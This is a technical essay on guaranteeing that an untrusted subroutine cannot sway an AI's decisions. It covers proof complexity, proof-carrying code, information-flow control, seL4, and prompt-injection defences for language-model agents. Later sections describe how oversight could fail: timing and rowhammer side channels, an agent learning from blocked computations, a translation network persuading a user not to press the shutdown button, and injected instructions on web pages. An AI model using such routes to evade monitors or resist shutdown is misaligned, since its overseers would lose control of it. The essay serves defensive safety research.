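Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, identified the conditions under which every true statement of a certain kind has a short proof. They define a proof system as any polynomial-time procedure that turns strings into true statements of that kind and can produce all of them. Each string is a proof of the statement the procedure turns it into. This definition covers ordinary logic and any other evidence that a computer can check quickly.

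Suppose some proof system of this kind had a short proof for every harmless circuit, where "short" means polynomial in the size of the circuit. The proofs would then be certificates, so non-influence would be in NP. Since non-influence is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP would be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then non-influence is in NP and has short certificates by definition.

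A long proof always exists, since a table of S's answers to all 2ⁿ inputs would serve as one. For 64 input bits, the table would fill about 2.3 exabytes. Cook and Reckhow knew of no proof system that guarantees proofs of less than exponential length, and they conjectured that no conventional system has short proofs for every true formula of propositional logic. Their conjecture is still open.

A short proof can also exist without anyone being able to find it. There are three possibilities:

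- **P equals NP.** Every harmless circuit has a short proof, and a fast algorithm can find it. Cook and Reckhow note that a fast algorithm could also determine whether any given statement of set theory has a proof of at most n symbols.
- **P differs from NP, but NP equals coNP.** Every harmless circuit has a short proof, but finding it may take too long.
- **NP differs from coNP.** Every proof system leaves some harmless circuits without a short proof.

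Most researchers expect the last of these. Programs with unlimited inputs pose a similar problem: for every sound formal system, there are harmless subroutines that it cannot prove harmless. With bounded inputs, the proofs exist, but some may be too long to write down.

### Proof-carrying code

None of this prevents a particular supplier from proving that a particular subroutine is harmless. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), described a practical way to use such proofs. The computer that will run the code is called the host, and the method has four steps:

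1. The host publishes a safety policy, which is a set of rules that the code must obey.
2. The supplier writes the code, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The host uses the code it received to write down a formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
4. The host checks that the proof establishes this formula. If it does, the host runs the code.

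The host has to trust its own proof checker, the procedure that generates the formula, and the hardware, but not the supplier or the tool that found the proof. If someone tampers with the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits the formula and the host rejects the code, or the altered code still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the method to operating systems, which sometimes need to run outside code in the kernel, their most sensitive part. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, it can run the code without monitoring it. They describe generating the proofs as the main practical difficulty.

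For a whitelist, the policy would be that the subroutine S cannot influence the decision. Suppose S reads a 64-bit number x and returns 1 only if x² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Testing every input would take centuries, but the supplier can send a three-case proof that S never returns 1. If x leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, then x² leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 1, respectively.

This proof is correct for whole numbers, but it may be wrong for the code. Many processors keep only the last 64 bits of a product. For x = 4,294,967,298, the full square leaves a remainder of 0, but its last 64 bits form a number that leaves a remainder of 2. S would then return 1 and influence the decision. Proof-carrying code can catch this mistake because the formula comes from the code that will run.

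The method works best when the supplier knows why the code is harmless. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it never goes wrong, and can turn that reason into a proof. A company that trains a neural network may have no better idea than its customers why the network behaves well.

Some honest vendors cannot provide a proof even for simple code. In the pseudorandom-generator example, a vendor who stores a random string in S knows that S is almost certainly harmless, but almost never has a fast way to prove it.

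### AIXI-tl

Marcus Hutter designed a decision program that whitelists subroutines by searching for proofs about them. He started from AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could run in principle, with a time limit t and a program length limit l.

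At each step, every program on AIXI-tl's list proposes an action and gives a number w, which is supposed to estimate the future reward from following that program. AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest w. Without some check on these numbers, a program could have its action chosen every time by giving an enormous w, whatever the action was.

Hutter therefore admits only programs whose estimates are never too high. He calls a program p a valid approximation, written VA(p), if w never exceeds the true expected reward from following p, at any step and after any history of actions and observations. The algorithm works as follows:

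1. Write down every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a limit on the length of proofs, and keep those that are proofs of VA(p) for some program p.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. At each step, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program takes longer than t, stop it and set its w to 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest w, observe the result, and return to step 3.

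VA(p) can be proved for some programs even though the true expected reward is not computable, because a computer can approximate the reward from below, with estimates that only increase. A program that runs this approximation for a fixed number of steps and outputs the result never overestimates the reward. With more steps, its estimates can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable value.

Hutter proved that AIXI-tl does at least as well as any program within the limits t and l that has a proof of validity within the limit l_P. Here "at least as well" means that the program AIXI-tl follows always has an estimate w at least as high as the other program's.

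Preparing the list takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, and each decision takes on the order of 2ˡ × t. Even if proofs were limited to 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the preparation would take around 10³⁰⁷ steps. With programs of at most 100 bits, each decision could require about 10³⁰ program runs. Hutter notes that the proof limit is typically much larger than the program limit, so the preparation accounts for most of the computation.

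Validity differs from non-influence because the programs on Hutter's list are supposed to determine the action. But both are difficult to prove for the same reason, which is that they must hold for every possible input. No algorithm can decide validity, because the history can be arbitrarily long. AIXI-tl avoids this problem by searching only for proofs up to a certain length. As Hutter acknowledges, it therefore ignores valid programs whose proofs are too long or do not exist.

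He also suggests making proofs easier by having the program check its own estimate at every step and set w to 0 whenever it cannot justify a higher number. Proving VA(p) then only requires showing that the program contains this check and that the check works.

In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike calls AIXI-tl "needlessly complicated" and argues that the formal system is another point of failure. He imagines a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but they cannot prove this. Leike uses the program to build a version of the universal machine that behaves exactly like the normal one, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does. He points out that limiting the computation available for approximating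 AIXI already gives a computable agent, without any proofs. This is a strong objection to AIXI-tl as an approximation of AIXI. It matters less to designers who want the proofs themselves, because an approximation without them gives no guarantee about any subroutine it uses.

### Proofs that must be long

The length of a proof depends on the rules for writing it. The best-understood example is the pigeonhole problem, on which clause-learning solvers fail. There are n + 1 pigeons and n holes. To state the problem as a formula, let the variable p(i, j) mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. One set of clauses requires each pigeon to sit in some hole, and another forbids any two pigeons from sharing a hole. For 10 holes, there are 110 variables and 561 clauses. A subroutine that returns 1 only when all the clauses are true is harmless, because there are too few holes for it ever to return 1.

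Resolution is a proof system with essentially one rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A proof that a formula is contradictory applies this rule until it derives an empty clause. When a clause-learning solver finds that a formula has no solution, its run amounts to such a proof. *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Nordström, 2015) therefore surveys resolution as a way to understand the solvers.

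Haken's *The intractability of resolution* (1985) proves a lower bound showing that resolution is hardly better than checking every case for the pigeonhole formulas. According to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, resolution proofs of these formulas need at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, while a simple proof by exhaustion takes about 2ⁿ.

Haken also noted that short proofs become possible with a small addition to the rules, called extended resolution, which lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. For the pigeonhole problem, the proof defines q(i, j) to be true if pigeon i sits in hole j, or if pigeon i sits in the last hole and the last pigeon sits in hole j. This removes the last pigeon and gives its place to whichever pigeon was in the last hole, leaving n pigeons in n − 1 holes, still without sharing. Repeating the step eventually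 puts two pigeons in one hole, a contradiction, and the whole proof has polynomial length.

Haken's theorem therefore rules out short resolution proofs that the pigeonhole subroutine is harmless, but designers can still vet it with a stronger proof system. Researchers have proved similar bounds for some stronger systems, but nobody has shown that any specific family of harmless circuits lacks short proofs in a system that allows the full range of ordinary mathematical reasoning. Proving such a bound for every proof system would settle whether NP equals coNP.

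A 2026 result extends the bounds a little further. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution*, studied a version of resolution that can also reason about whether a sum of bits is odd or even. Each pigeon's hole is now written as a binary number with ℓ bits, so there are n = 2^ℓ holes. Braun proved that every proof in this system has more than e^(n/(32768ℓ²)) lines when ℓ is at least 32. At ℓ = 32, this is about 4 × 10⁵⁵ lines, but the formula itself already has about 4 × 10²⁸ clauses. The theorem describes how proof length grows, and it does not apply to any formula that a designer could store. (Braun made no attempt to find the best constants.)

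### A finite counterpart of Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a subroutine S reads a string and returns 1 if the string is a proof in Peano arithmetic that 0 = 1. If the string can have any length, S is harmless exactly when Peano arithmetic is consistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that S is harmless.

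Now suppose S accepts only strings of up to n bits. A proof that S is harmless exists, since one can list all the strings and check each one, but this proof would be exponentially long. In 1979, Harvey Friedman asked whether a polynomial length is enough. It is, and *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the result.

The short proof works because a string of n bits can only contain formulas of limited complexity. Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to a given complexity, though not for all its formulas. Using this definition, it can prove that the axioms are true, that each step of reasoning preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is false, so no string of n bits can be a proof of 0 = 1. The length of the whole proof is polynomial in n.

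Friedman also proved a lower bound, by adapting Gödel's argument. His proof uses a sentence that means "This sentence has no proof of n symbols or fewer". The sentence must be true, because a proof that short would make it false, so any proof of it has more than n symbols. It has a short derivation from the statement that the system has no proof of a contradiction within a certain length, so any proof of that statement needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0.

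The claim therefore has no proof in Peano arithmetic when input length is unlimited, but with a limit it has a proof whose length is polynomial in the number of bits that S reads.

The choice of axioms still matters. Call the designers' axioms A, and suppose S searches for contradictions in a stronger set of axioms B. Pudlák conjectures that for every A there is some B for which the proofs in A are longer than any polynomial. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a more specific form of his conjecture, in which B is A plus the axiom that A is consistent. But Pavel Hrubeš showed that the proofs can sometimes stay short even when B adds a true axiom that is unprovable in A. Pudlák's conjecture would imply that NP differs from coNP, so it is likely to be extremely difficult to prove.

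Stronger axioms can make proofs much shorter. If B proves that A is consistent, then B can prove in only about log n symbols that A has no contradiction of length n, by substituting n into the general statement. But the designers then have to believe B, since, as Pudlák remarks about consistency proofs, a proof from axioms that nobody has reason to trust is useless. The designers also have to fix the axioms in advance, because a vendor who could choose them could add "S is harmless" to the list.

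### The no-coincidence conjecture

Perhaps designers could accept something weaker than a proof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimal digits of π instead of 10%, we would expect an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* develops this idea into a conjecture about circuits.

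ARC considers reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always produce different outputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. A circuit has the surprising property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 that do. The chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns the zeros at the end of each of these inputs into ones.

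The conjecture is that a polynomial-time checker exists with these features:

- For every circuit that has the property P, there is a short string, the explanation, that makes the checker accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no string makes the checker accept.

If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the explanations would be proofs, and ARC notes that the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The actual conjecture allows some errors, which makes it much weaker, and ARC believes it is true.

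ARC first tried a version close to the running example, in which the surprising property was that a circuit always returns 1. This didn't work because a checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it returned 1 each time. Such a checker needs no explanation and would probably miss rare exceptions. Some common ways of generating random circuits also mostly produce circuits whose output never changes, so the property isn't surprising in those circuits.

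The final version is still closely connected to non-influence. Given a circuit S with n inputs, one can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves all three unchanged if S(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if S(x) = 0. The reversible circuit has property P exactly when S never returns 1. (A footnote in ARC's post states this the wrong way round, but the construction works.) So if the conjecture is true, every harmless S has a short explanation that the checker accepts.

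The checker might also accept a harmful S. The conjecture limits errors only on random circuits, and circuits built from subroutines are a tiny share of those. ARC acknowledges that some wrong acceptances are unavoidable, because a circuit can have a structure that makes the property plausible without guaranteeing it. ARC can accept these errors because it wants to find out whether neural networks have explanations that a computer can use. But a whitelist needs a guarantee that covers the remaining 1%, because a vendor could choose a circuit that the checker wrongly accepts.

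There is little evidence about the conjecture either way. ARC's Eric Neyman reports that, in experiments, the small reversible circuits with the property had a very obvious structure. A set of personal research notes, *refuting NCP*, suggests that the principle holds for many compressible systems but not in general. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a further assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

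*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes testing the idea on neural networks instead. It proves that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if their activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. The tanh function meets this condition, and ReLU does so after a constant shift. A surprising pattern in the outputs of such a network would then need an explanation, as it does in a reversible circuit.

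### Provably safe systems and AI-written proofs

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose applying proof-carrying code to advanced AI as a whole. Powerful AI systems would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets requirements set by people, on hardware that blocks all other code. AI would do the difficult work of writing the code and finding the proofs. It would also extract what neural networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary programs, which are easier to verify. People would need to trust only a simple proof checker, since even a far more intelligent system cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

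The hardness results do not refute this proposal, because they concern methods that must work for every subroutine. Tegmark and Omohundro only need enough useful subroutines that have proofs of manageable length. Non-influence also suits their approach better than most safety requirements. Designers would need a mathematical model of people and the world to state "never harm anyone" formally, but they can state non-influence in terms of two programs and a set of inputs.

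The weakest part of the proposal is turning networks into ordinary programs. Nobody has extracted a complete program from a large language model, and even in small transformers, compact proofs give looser guarantees because the explanation leaves out small deviations. A program that captures only the understandable part of a network might be easy to verify but much less useful. Tegmark and Omohundro make a good case for demanding proofs, but there is much less evidence that the most capable subroutines could come with them.

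Their expectation that AI would become good at finding proofs looks more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2023. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine describes the result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. AI has also helped to prove that some kinds of proofs must be large. Braun developed the theorem about pigeonhole proofs with substantial help from Claude and GPT models, and verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. Jin (2026), in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the core idea for showing that certain algebraic proofs need exponentially large coefficients.

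Better provers can find proofs faster, but they cannot make the shortest proof any shorter. If the shortest proof that S is harmless has a billion lines, a good prover could find it where a weaker one would fail, and a computer could then check it. If it has 2¹⁰⁰ lines, it is too long for any computer to write down or check. In AIXI-tl, a good prover could replace the search through all strings of l_P bits, as Hutter suggested, but programs without short proofs would still be missing from the list.

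A prover can, however, choose a better proof system. A clause-learning solver works within resolution and fails on large pigeonhole formulas, while an AI that writes proofs in Lean can prove them with a counting argument. Since the known lower bounds apply only to fairly weak systems, AI provers may succeed on many subroutines that current solvers can't handle. It is hard to predict how many from their record in mathematics, because mathematicians choose problems they find interesting, and a vendor's module may be harmless for a long list of uninteresting reasons.

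Designers who accept an AI-written proof still have to read the statement it proves. A checker would accept a correct proof that the square of an integer never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, but that proof would not apply to a processor that keeps only the last 64 bits of the square. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people can examine it carefully even when the proof is too long to read.

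AI could help most by writing the subroutine and the proof together. If it cannot prove that one version of S is harmless, it can discard that version and write a simpler one that does the same job. This is closer to how Necula and Lee expected suppliers to work, and only one of the many acceptable versions needs to be provably harmless. This approach does not help with a trained network that nobody knows how to rewrite.

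## Can the decision program be built so that the question need not be answered?

Designers who cannot prove that a trained network S is harmless can instead change the decision program D that calls it. Because they write D themselves, they can keep S's answer from reaching the decision. S then cannot influence the decision, whatever it computes, so nobody has to analyze it.

The simplest way is never to call S, but the designers may need its output for something else. For example, the translation network should affect an assistant's reply but not whether the assistant shuts down. Computer security has several ways to guarantee this kind of separation.

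### Security types

A type system is a set of rules that a computer checks against a program's text before running it. Most type systems catch mistakes such as adding a number to a word. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, wrote rules that control where information can go. Each variable has a level, and two levels are enough here. The variables "action" and "button" are trusted, while "answer" (what S returned) and "reply" are untrusted. Information may flow from trusted variables to untrusted ones, but not back:

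- **Assignments.** A trusted variable can only receive a value computed from constants and other trusted variables.
- **Conditions.** If a condition depends on an untrusted variable, the commands it controls can only change untrusted variables.

The second rule is necessary because a program can copy a value without assigning it directly. In the fourth program below, neither assignment uses the answer, but the action still reveals whether the answer was 1.

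| Program | Verdict | Can the answer change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| action := button | Accepted | No |
| reply := answer | Accepted | No |
| action := answer | Rejected | Yes |
| if answer = 1 then action := 0 else action := 1 | Rejected | Yes |
| if answer = 1 then action := 1 else action := 1 | Rejected | No |
| action := answer − answer | Rejected | No |

Some flows are less obvious. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a program that starts with an array of zeros, writes a 1 at the position given by a secret number, and then recovers the number by searching the array for the 1. A type system for a language with arrays has to catch this flow too.

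Volpano and colleagues proved that if a program satisfies their rules, its trusted variables end with the same values whatever answer S gives, provided every run finishes.

The last two programs in the table are harmless, but the rules reject them because the rules check only which variables appear where. This is also why Rice's theorem does not apply. The fifth program always sets the action to 1, as does the program "action := 1", which the rules accept. Of two programs that compute the same function, one can therefore pass the check while the other fails, so passing is not a semantic property. The check also avoids NP-hardness, because the form of each command determines which rule applies and a computer never has to search through possible inputs.

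The drawback is false alarms. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2020) describes their number as unmanageable for real programs, even with the best current tools. False alarms may matter less here than for outside code, since the designers can rewrite their own decision program until it passes. But rewriting won't help if the decision really does depend on S, as in the running example.

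The proviso about finishing also leaves a gap. The rules accept this program:

while answer = 1 do reply := 0; action := 1

If S returns 1, the loop never ends and the program never acts. Randomness causes a different problem, because it can make two runs differ even if S has no influence. Volpano and colleagues point out that their theorem fails if a trusted variable can receive a random number. One solution is to treat the random numbers as part of the input and compare runs that use the same ones.

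### Running the program twice

Secure multi-execution changes how a program runs, so nobody has to decide whether to accept it. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, run the program once for each security level. With two levels, it works as follows:

1. The trusted run receives the default, d, in place of S's answer. Only this run can choose the action.
2. The untrusted run receives S's real answer. It can write the reply, but the system ignores any action it chooses.

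The action is therefore always D(x, d), the baseline in the definition of non-influence. S cannot change the action because the run that chooses it never receives S's answer.

Devriese and Piessens designed the method for web browsers. One of their examples is a script on an e-mail page that hides the text of a message in the address of an image, so that requesting the image sends the message to an outside server. Under multi-execution, the run that contacts the server receives a default value instead of the message, so the request contains only that value.

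If the program already kept the two levels apart, including in whether it finished, multi-execution doesn't change what it does, so there are no false alarms. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the method never determines whether the original program was safe. It produces a safe program in either case, silently changing the behavior of an unsafe one. If the two runs choose different actions, the system can report that S would have influenced this decision, but this answers the question only for one input, which was always easy to do.

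Devriese and Piessens measured the extra time and memory needed in a JavaScript engine with two levels. When the runs took place one after the other, most benchmarks took at least twice as long. When the runs took place at the same time on two processor cores, the standard benchmarks took only 2% to 25% longer, but memory use rose by 50% to 100%. A benchmark that mostly waited for input and output finished sooner, because each run skipped some of the waiting.

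Running time can be much longer with more levels. Algehed and Flanagan proved that any secure method that leaves safe programs unchanged and treats the program as a black box takes time exponential in the number of parties whose data it keeps apart. With 30 vendors, there are about a billion combinations of vendors that might be allowed to affect some output. They also proved that every secure method that leaves safe programs unchanged is equivalent to multi-execution, up to a polynomial difference in running time, so reading the code doesn't remove the need for multi-execution. Designers who only want to protect one decision from all 30 vendors need just two runs, one with every vendor's answer and one with none.

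### The seL4 kernel

Both methods assume that S can't reach the decision program in some other way, for example by overwriting its memory. An operating-system kernel normally enforces this, so the guarantee depends on whether the kernel works.

In 2013, Toby Murray, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for seL4, a kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of C. An administrator divides the system into partitions and specifies which ones may send information to which others. The proof shows that the kernel enforces this policy, whatever programs run inside the partitions. If the policy has no path from S's partition to the decision program's partition, even a malicious S cannot affect the decision through the channels the proof covers.

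They first proved that no single step of an abstract model of the kernel lets information cross a forbidden boundary, then extended this to runs of any length. They could apply the result to the kernel's C code because an earlier proof had shown that the code behaves as the model describes.

The proof is about one particular kernel, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out. NP-hardness does not rule it out either, because people found the proof once and its length does not depend on S. In proof-carrying code, by contrast, each new subroutine needs its own proof.

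The earlier proof about the C code took about 20 person-years, including tool development. The information-flow proof also required a fixed schedule for the partitions, so that one could not affect when another ran. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not cover information that passes through small differences in timing.

### Choosing how much influence to allow

These methods all protect a decision by keeping S's answer from reaching it. This works for the translation network, but a veto must be able to change the decision, so its designer has to choose which influence to allow.

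One option is to limit the answers that the decision program accepts from S. Suppose S is a route planner, and the program accepts only a number from 1 to 8, each standing for a route that the designers have already approved. S can then pass at most 3 bits per decision. To guarantee that the vehicle always takes an approved route, the designers only need to check what their own program does with each of the eight numbers, without examining S.

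The number of bits is a poor measure of harm, though, because a single bit can determine whether an alarm sounds. Small amounts also add up. Anyone who records 1,000 route choices could receive 3,000 bits, enough for a short message.

In security research, a system declassifies secret information when it deliberately releases it, and endorses untrusted information when it deliberately treats it as trusted. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* develops a version of multi-execution that allows declassification. Volpano and colleagues discuss a proposed command that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. They concede that it seems useful in practice, but their soundness theorem fails for a language that includes it, and they found it hard to say what the remaining checks would guarantee.

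### Side channels

The definition of non-influence covers only S's answer, so it ignores other effects such as running time. If S always returns the default but takes one second on some inputs and two on others, it still affects when the decision program acts. Devriese and Piessens give an example of a program that runs a long loop if a secret bit is 1, and then reads the clock to recover the bit.

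Designers can close the timing channel by making the decision program always wait for the full time limit before acting, but every decision then takes as long as the slowest. They can also reserve a fixed amount of memory for S, so that it cannot crash the decision program by using too much. Multi-execution closes the timing channel if the trusted run never has to wait for the untrusted one.

*Side-channels*, a forum post about confining AI systems, argues that stopping information from leaking out of a computation is very hard, but stopping it from getting in may be feasible. Leaks are hard to stop because someone outside can time the computer precisely, listen to it or measure its magnetic field. But a deterministic function computed correctly depends only on its inputs, so a program inside it can't learn anything else about the outside world. The post recommends removing access to clocks,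 networks and sources of randomness, and using error-correcting memory. Its author is confident that a lab that did this, and chose its training data carefully, could prevent a specialized AI from learning any virology.

The argument also applies to the decision program. If that program is deterministic and reads neither a clock nor anything S can write to, S's timing and heat should not affect its decisions.

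Commenters mostly questioned whether real hardware behaves like a mathematical function. One noted that rounding errors can reveal how many processor cores added up a list of numbers. Others mentioned Spectre, a class of attacks in which confined code uses timing to read memory it should not be able to access. The post's author replied that such attacks need a clock or a substitute for one. A commenter then suggested building a clock out of rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly writing to one part of a memory chip flips bits in a neighboring part. Rowhammer threatens a whitelist even more directly, because S could use it to change the decision program's memory.

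Random memory errors seem to be a much smaller problem. The author cites rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and estimates that training GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours, which puts the chance of even one fault during training at about 6% at most. Deliberate attacks on hardware flaws are more worrying, since an attacker can repeat them until one works. The software that runs blockchain contracts already enforces determinism, so determinism is practical for some programs, but it doesn't protect against a flawed chip.

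The output of S may also change what people do after reading it, and no isolation of the computer can prevent this. A translation network that cannot affect the shutdown decision could still write a reply that persuades the user not to press the button. Non-influence is defined by comparing two runs on the same input x, so it does not cover a subroutine's effect on later inputs.

### Limiting what the agent can work out

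A more ambitious design would let an agent run almost any computation except those that help it predict, and so manipulate, the people who oversee it. The design would limit logical information, which is what one can learn from the result of a computation. Keeping data about people away from the agent is not enough, because a powerful agent might still work out a lot about them by reasoning.

Suppose the agent proposes plans, and a person, H, approves or rejects them. Let K be the list of results the agent already has. When it asks to run a new computation X, an overseer works as follows:

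1. Use K to predict how H would respond to various plans.
2. Predict H's responses again, this time using K together with X's output.
3. If the second set of predictions is much more certain, block X. Otherwise, run it and add the result to K.

The overseer must be at least as good at prediction as the agent. If the agent could use K to predict H well, the overseer could too, and it would have blocked one of the computations that made the prediction possible. Like non-influence, the test compares cases with and without the result, but it measures a change in beliefs about H instead of a change in the action.

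The design has several serious problems:

- **Blocking is informative.** When the overseer blocks X, the agent learns that X reveals something about H.
- **Old results can become informative.** As K grows, the overseer needs more time just to read it. With more time to think, it may find that results it approved earlier reveal a lot about H.
- **A very good overseer blocks nothing.** If it can already predict H perfectly, no computation makes its predictions more certain.
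- **Total uncertainty is the wrong measure.** Suppose H gives a verdict and an explanation, with 1 bit of uncertainty about the verdict and 10 about the explanation. A computation might reveal the verdict while raising the uncertainty about the explanation to 11 bits. The total is unchanged, so the overseer allows it, and the agent now knows which plans H will approve.
- **X might be dangerous itself.** It could be a capable program that searches for an output that the overseer will misjudge.

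Even if designers solved these problems, the agent would be of little use. To find a plan that H would like, it has to learn something about what H approves of, and the overseer has to block that information. This is a more general form of the problem with the veto. The design also may not keep people safe, because an agent can do a lot of damage without predicting anyone.

### Information-flow control for language-model agents

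Since 2024, researchers have applied these methods to agents built from language models. They mainly want to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an e-mail or web page and the agent follows them. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the goal as keeping untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions without authorization.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach. The software around the model labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Nobody can see which parts of its input the model used, so anything it writes after reading untrusted data counts as untrusted. Before each consequential action, such as sending money, the software checks the labels. If untrusted data could have affected the choice, the software blocks the action or asks a person to approve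 it.

With only this rule, an agent that reads a single e-mail can no longer act on its own. The systems CaMeL and FIDES therefore divide the work between two models. One plans the actions and sees only the names of variables that contain untrusted text, while the other reads the text but cannot act. In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what the text contains. FIDES lets the planner read a variable but treats everything the planner does afterward as untrusted.

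The second model is in much the same position as the subroutine S. Even if it is an enormous network that nobody understands, the guarantee holds, because the surrounding software provides it. But these systems assume that the first model, the planner, is trustworthy, so they protect its decisions from untrusted data but not from its own flaws.

On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, these defenses reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by as much as 30%. Kolluri and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, because the undefended agents acted without the human approvals that a careful user would demand. They compared agents that all ask for approval whenever they can't show that an action is safe, and built a new one, Prudentia, which knows the rules and plans around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results were:

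| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

So information-flow control reduces the need for supervision, but even the best agent could not complete about 40% of the tasks on its own.

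How often the agent needs approval depends largely on whether the task requires untrusted data to influence its actions. On a second benchmark, WASP, agents had to comment on a post or vote for it while attackers hid instructions on the page. The tasks don't depend on what the page's users wrote, so Prudentia never had to read it. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the unprotected agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website.

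When a task depends on untrusted data, someone has to allow that data to influence the decision. If an e-mail lists ten things to do, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. The guarantee then depends on whether the user noticed anything wrong with the e-mail.

Labels also tend to spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that pass information to one another, without using a language model. Once an agent receives sensitive information, everything it does later counts as sensitive. When 4 of the 20 steps in a task introduced sensitive information, sending all messages through a central agent raised the share of affected steps by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents reduced the spread, but linking them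 all directly takes 10 connections for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and each connection needs monitoring. Even the best arrangement could not stop the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove labels.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that methods based on multiple runs or hidden variables also slow agents down substantially, which makes them impractical where a quick response matters.

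Removing a label automatically would require knowing whether the untrusted text affected what the model wrote. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to detect this influence by looking for paraphrased content, effects on the agent's decisions, and information that returns later through its memory. In 400 test scenarios, it identified flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions much more accurately than FIDES. But it examines records after the agent has acted, and good test results do not guarantee that it catches every flow. A guarantee would require proving that a particular text cannot influence a particular model's output, which is the kind of question the labels were meant to avoid.

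## Which limit do the published arguments about AI support?

Several papers apply the theorems from earlier sections to the question of whether a whole AI system is safe, contained or aligned (meaning it does what its designers intended), not whether a subroutine can change one decision. Their conclusions differ, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about inputs, running time and memory.

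### Containment and the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues for undecidability. It uses the halting problem and Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine, for every AI, whether the AI will harm people or whether people can contain it.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives a short proof of the same kind. It uses an agent that does something catastrophic if a given machine M halts and otherwise does nothing. Nayebi is considering an agent that an attacker has rewritten, so its owners can't assume anything about its code.

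The proof is correct, but it needs an agent that can simulate M for as long as M runs. If the agent has to stop after a fixed number of steps, the proof no longer works.

Undecidability also rules out only a general method. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) points out that we trust sorting programs because someone can prove that their output is always in order. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly. If undecidability meant that nobody could show that a particular AI is safe, it would also mean that nobody could show that a particular sorting program works.

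Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a version of Turing's argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. In their version, an AI contains a copy of its verifier, V, runs V on its own code, and does the opposite of what V outputs.

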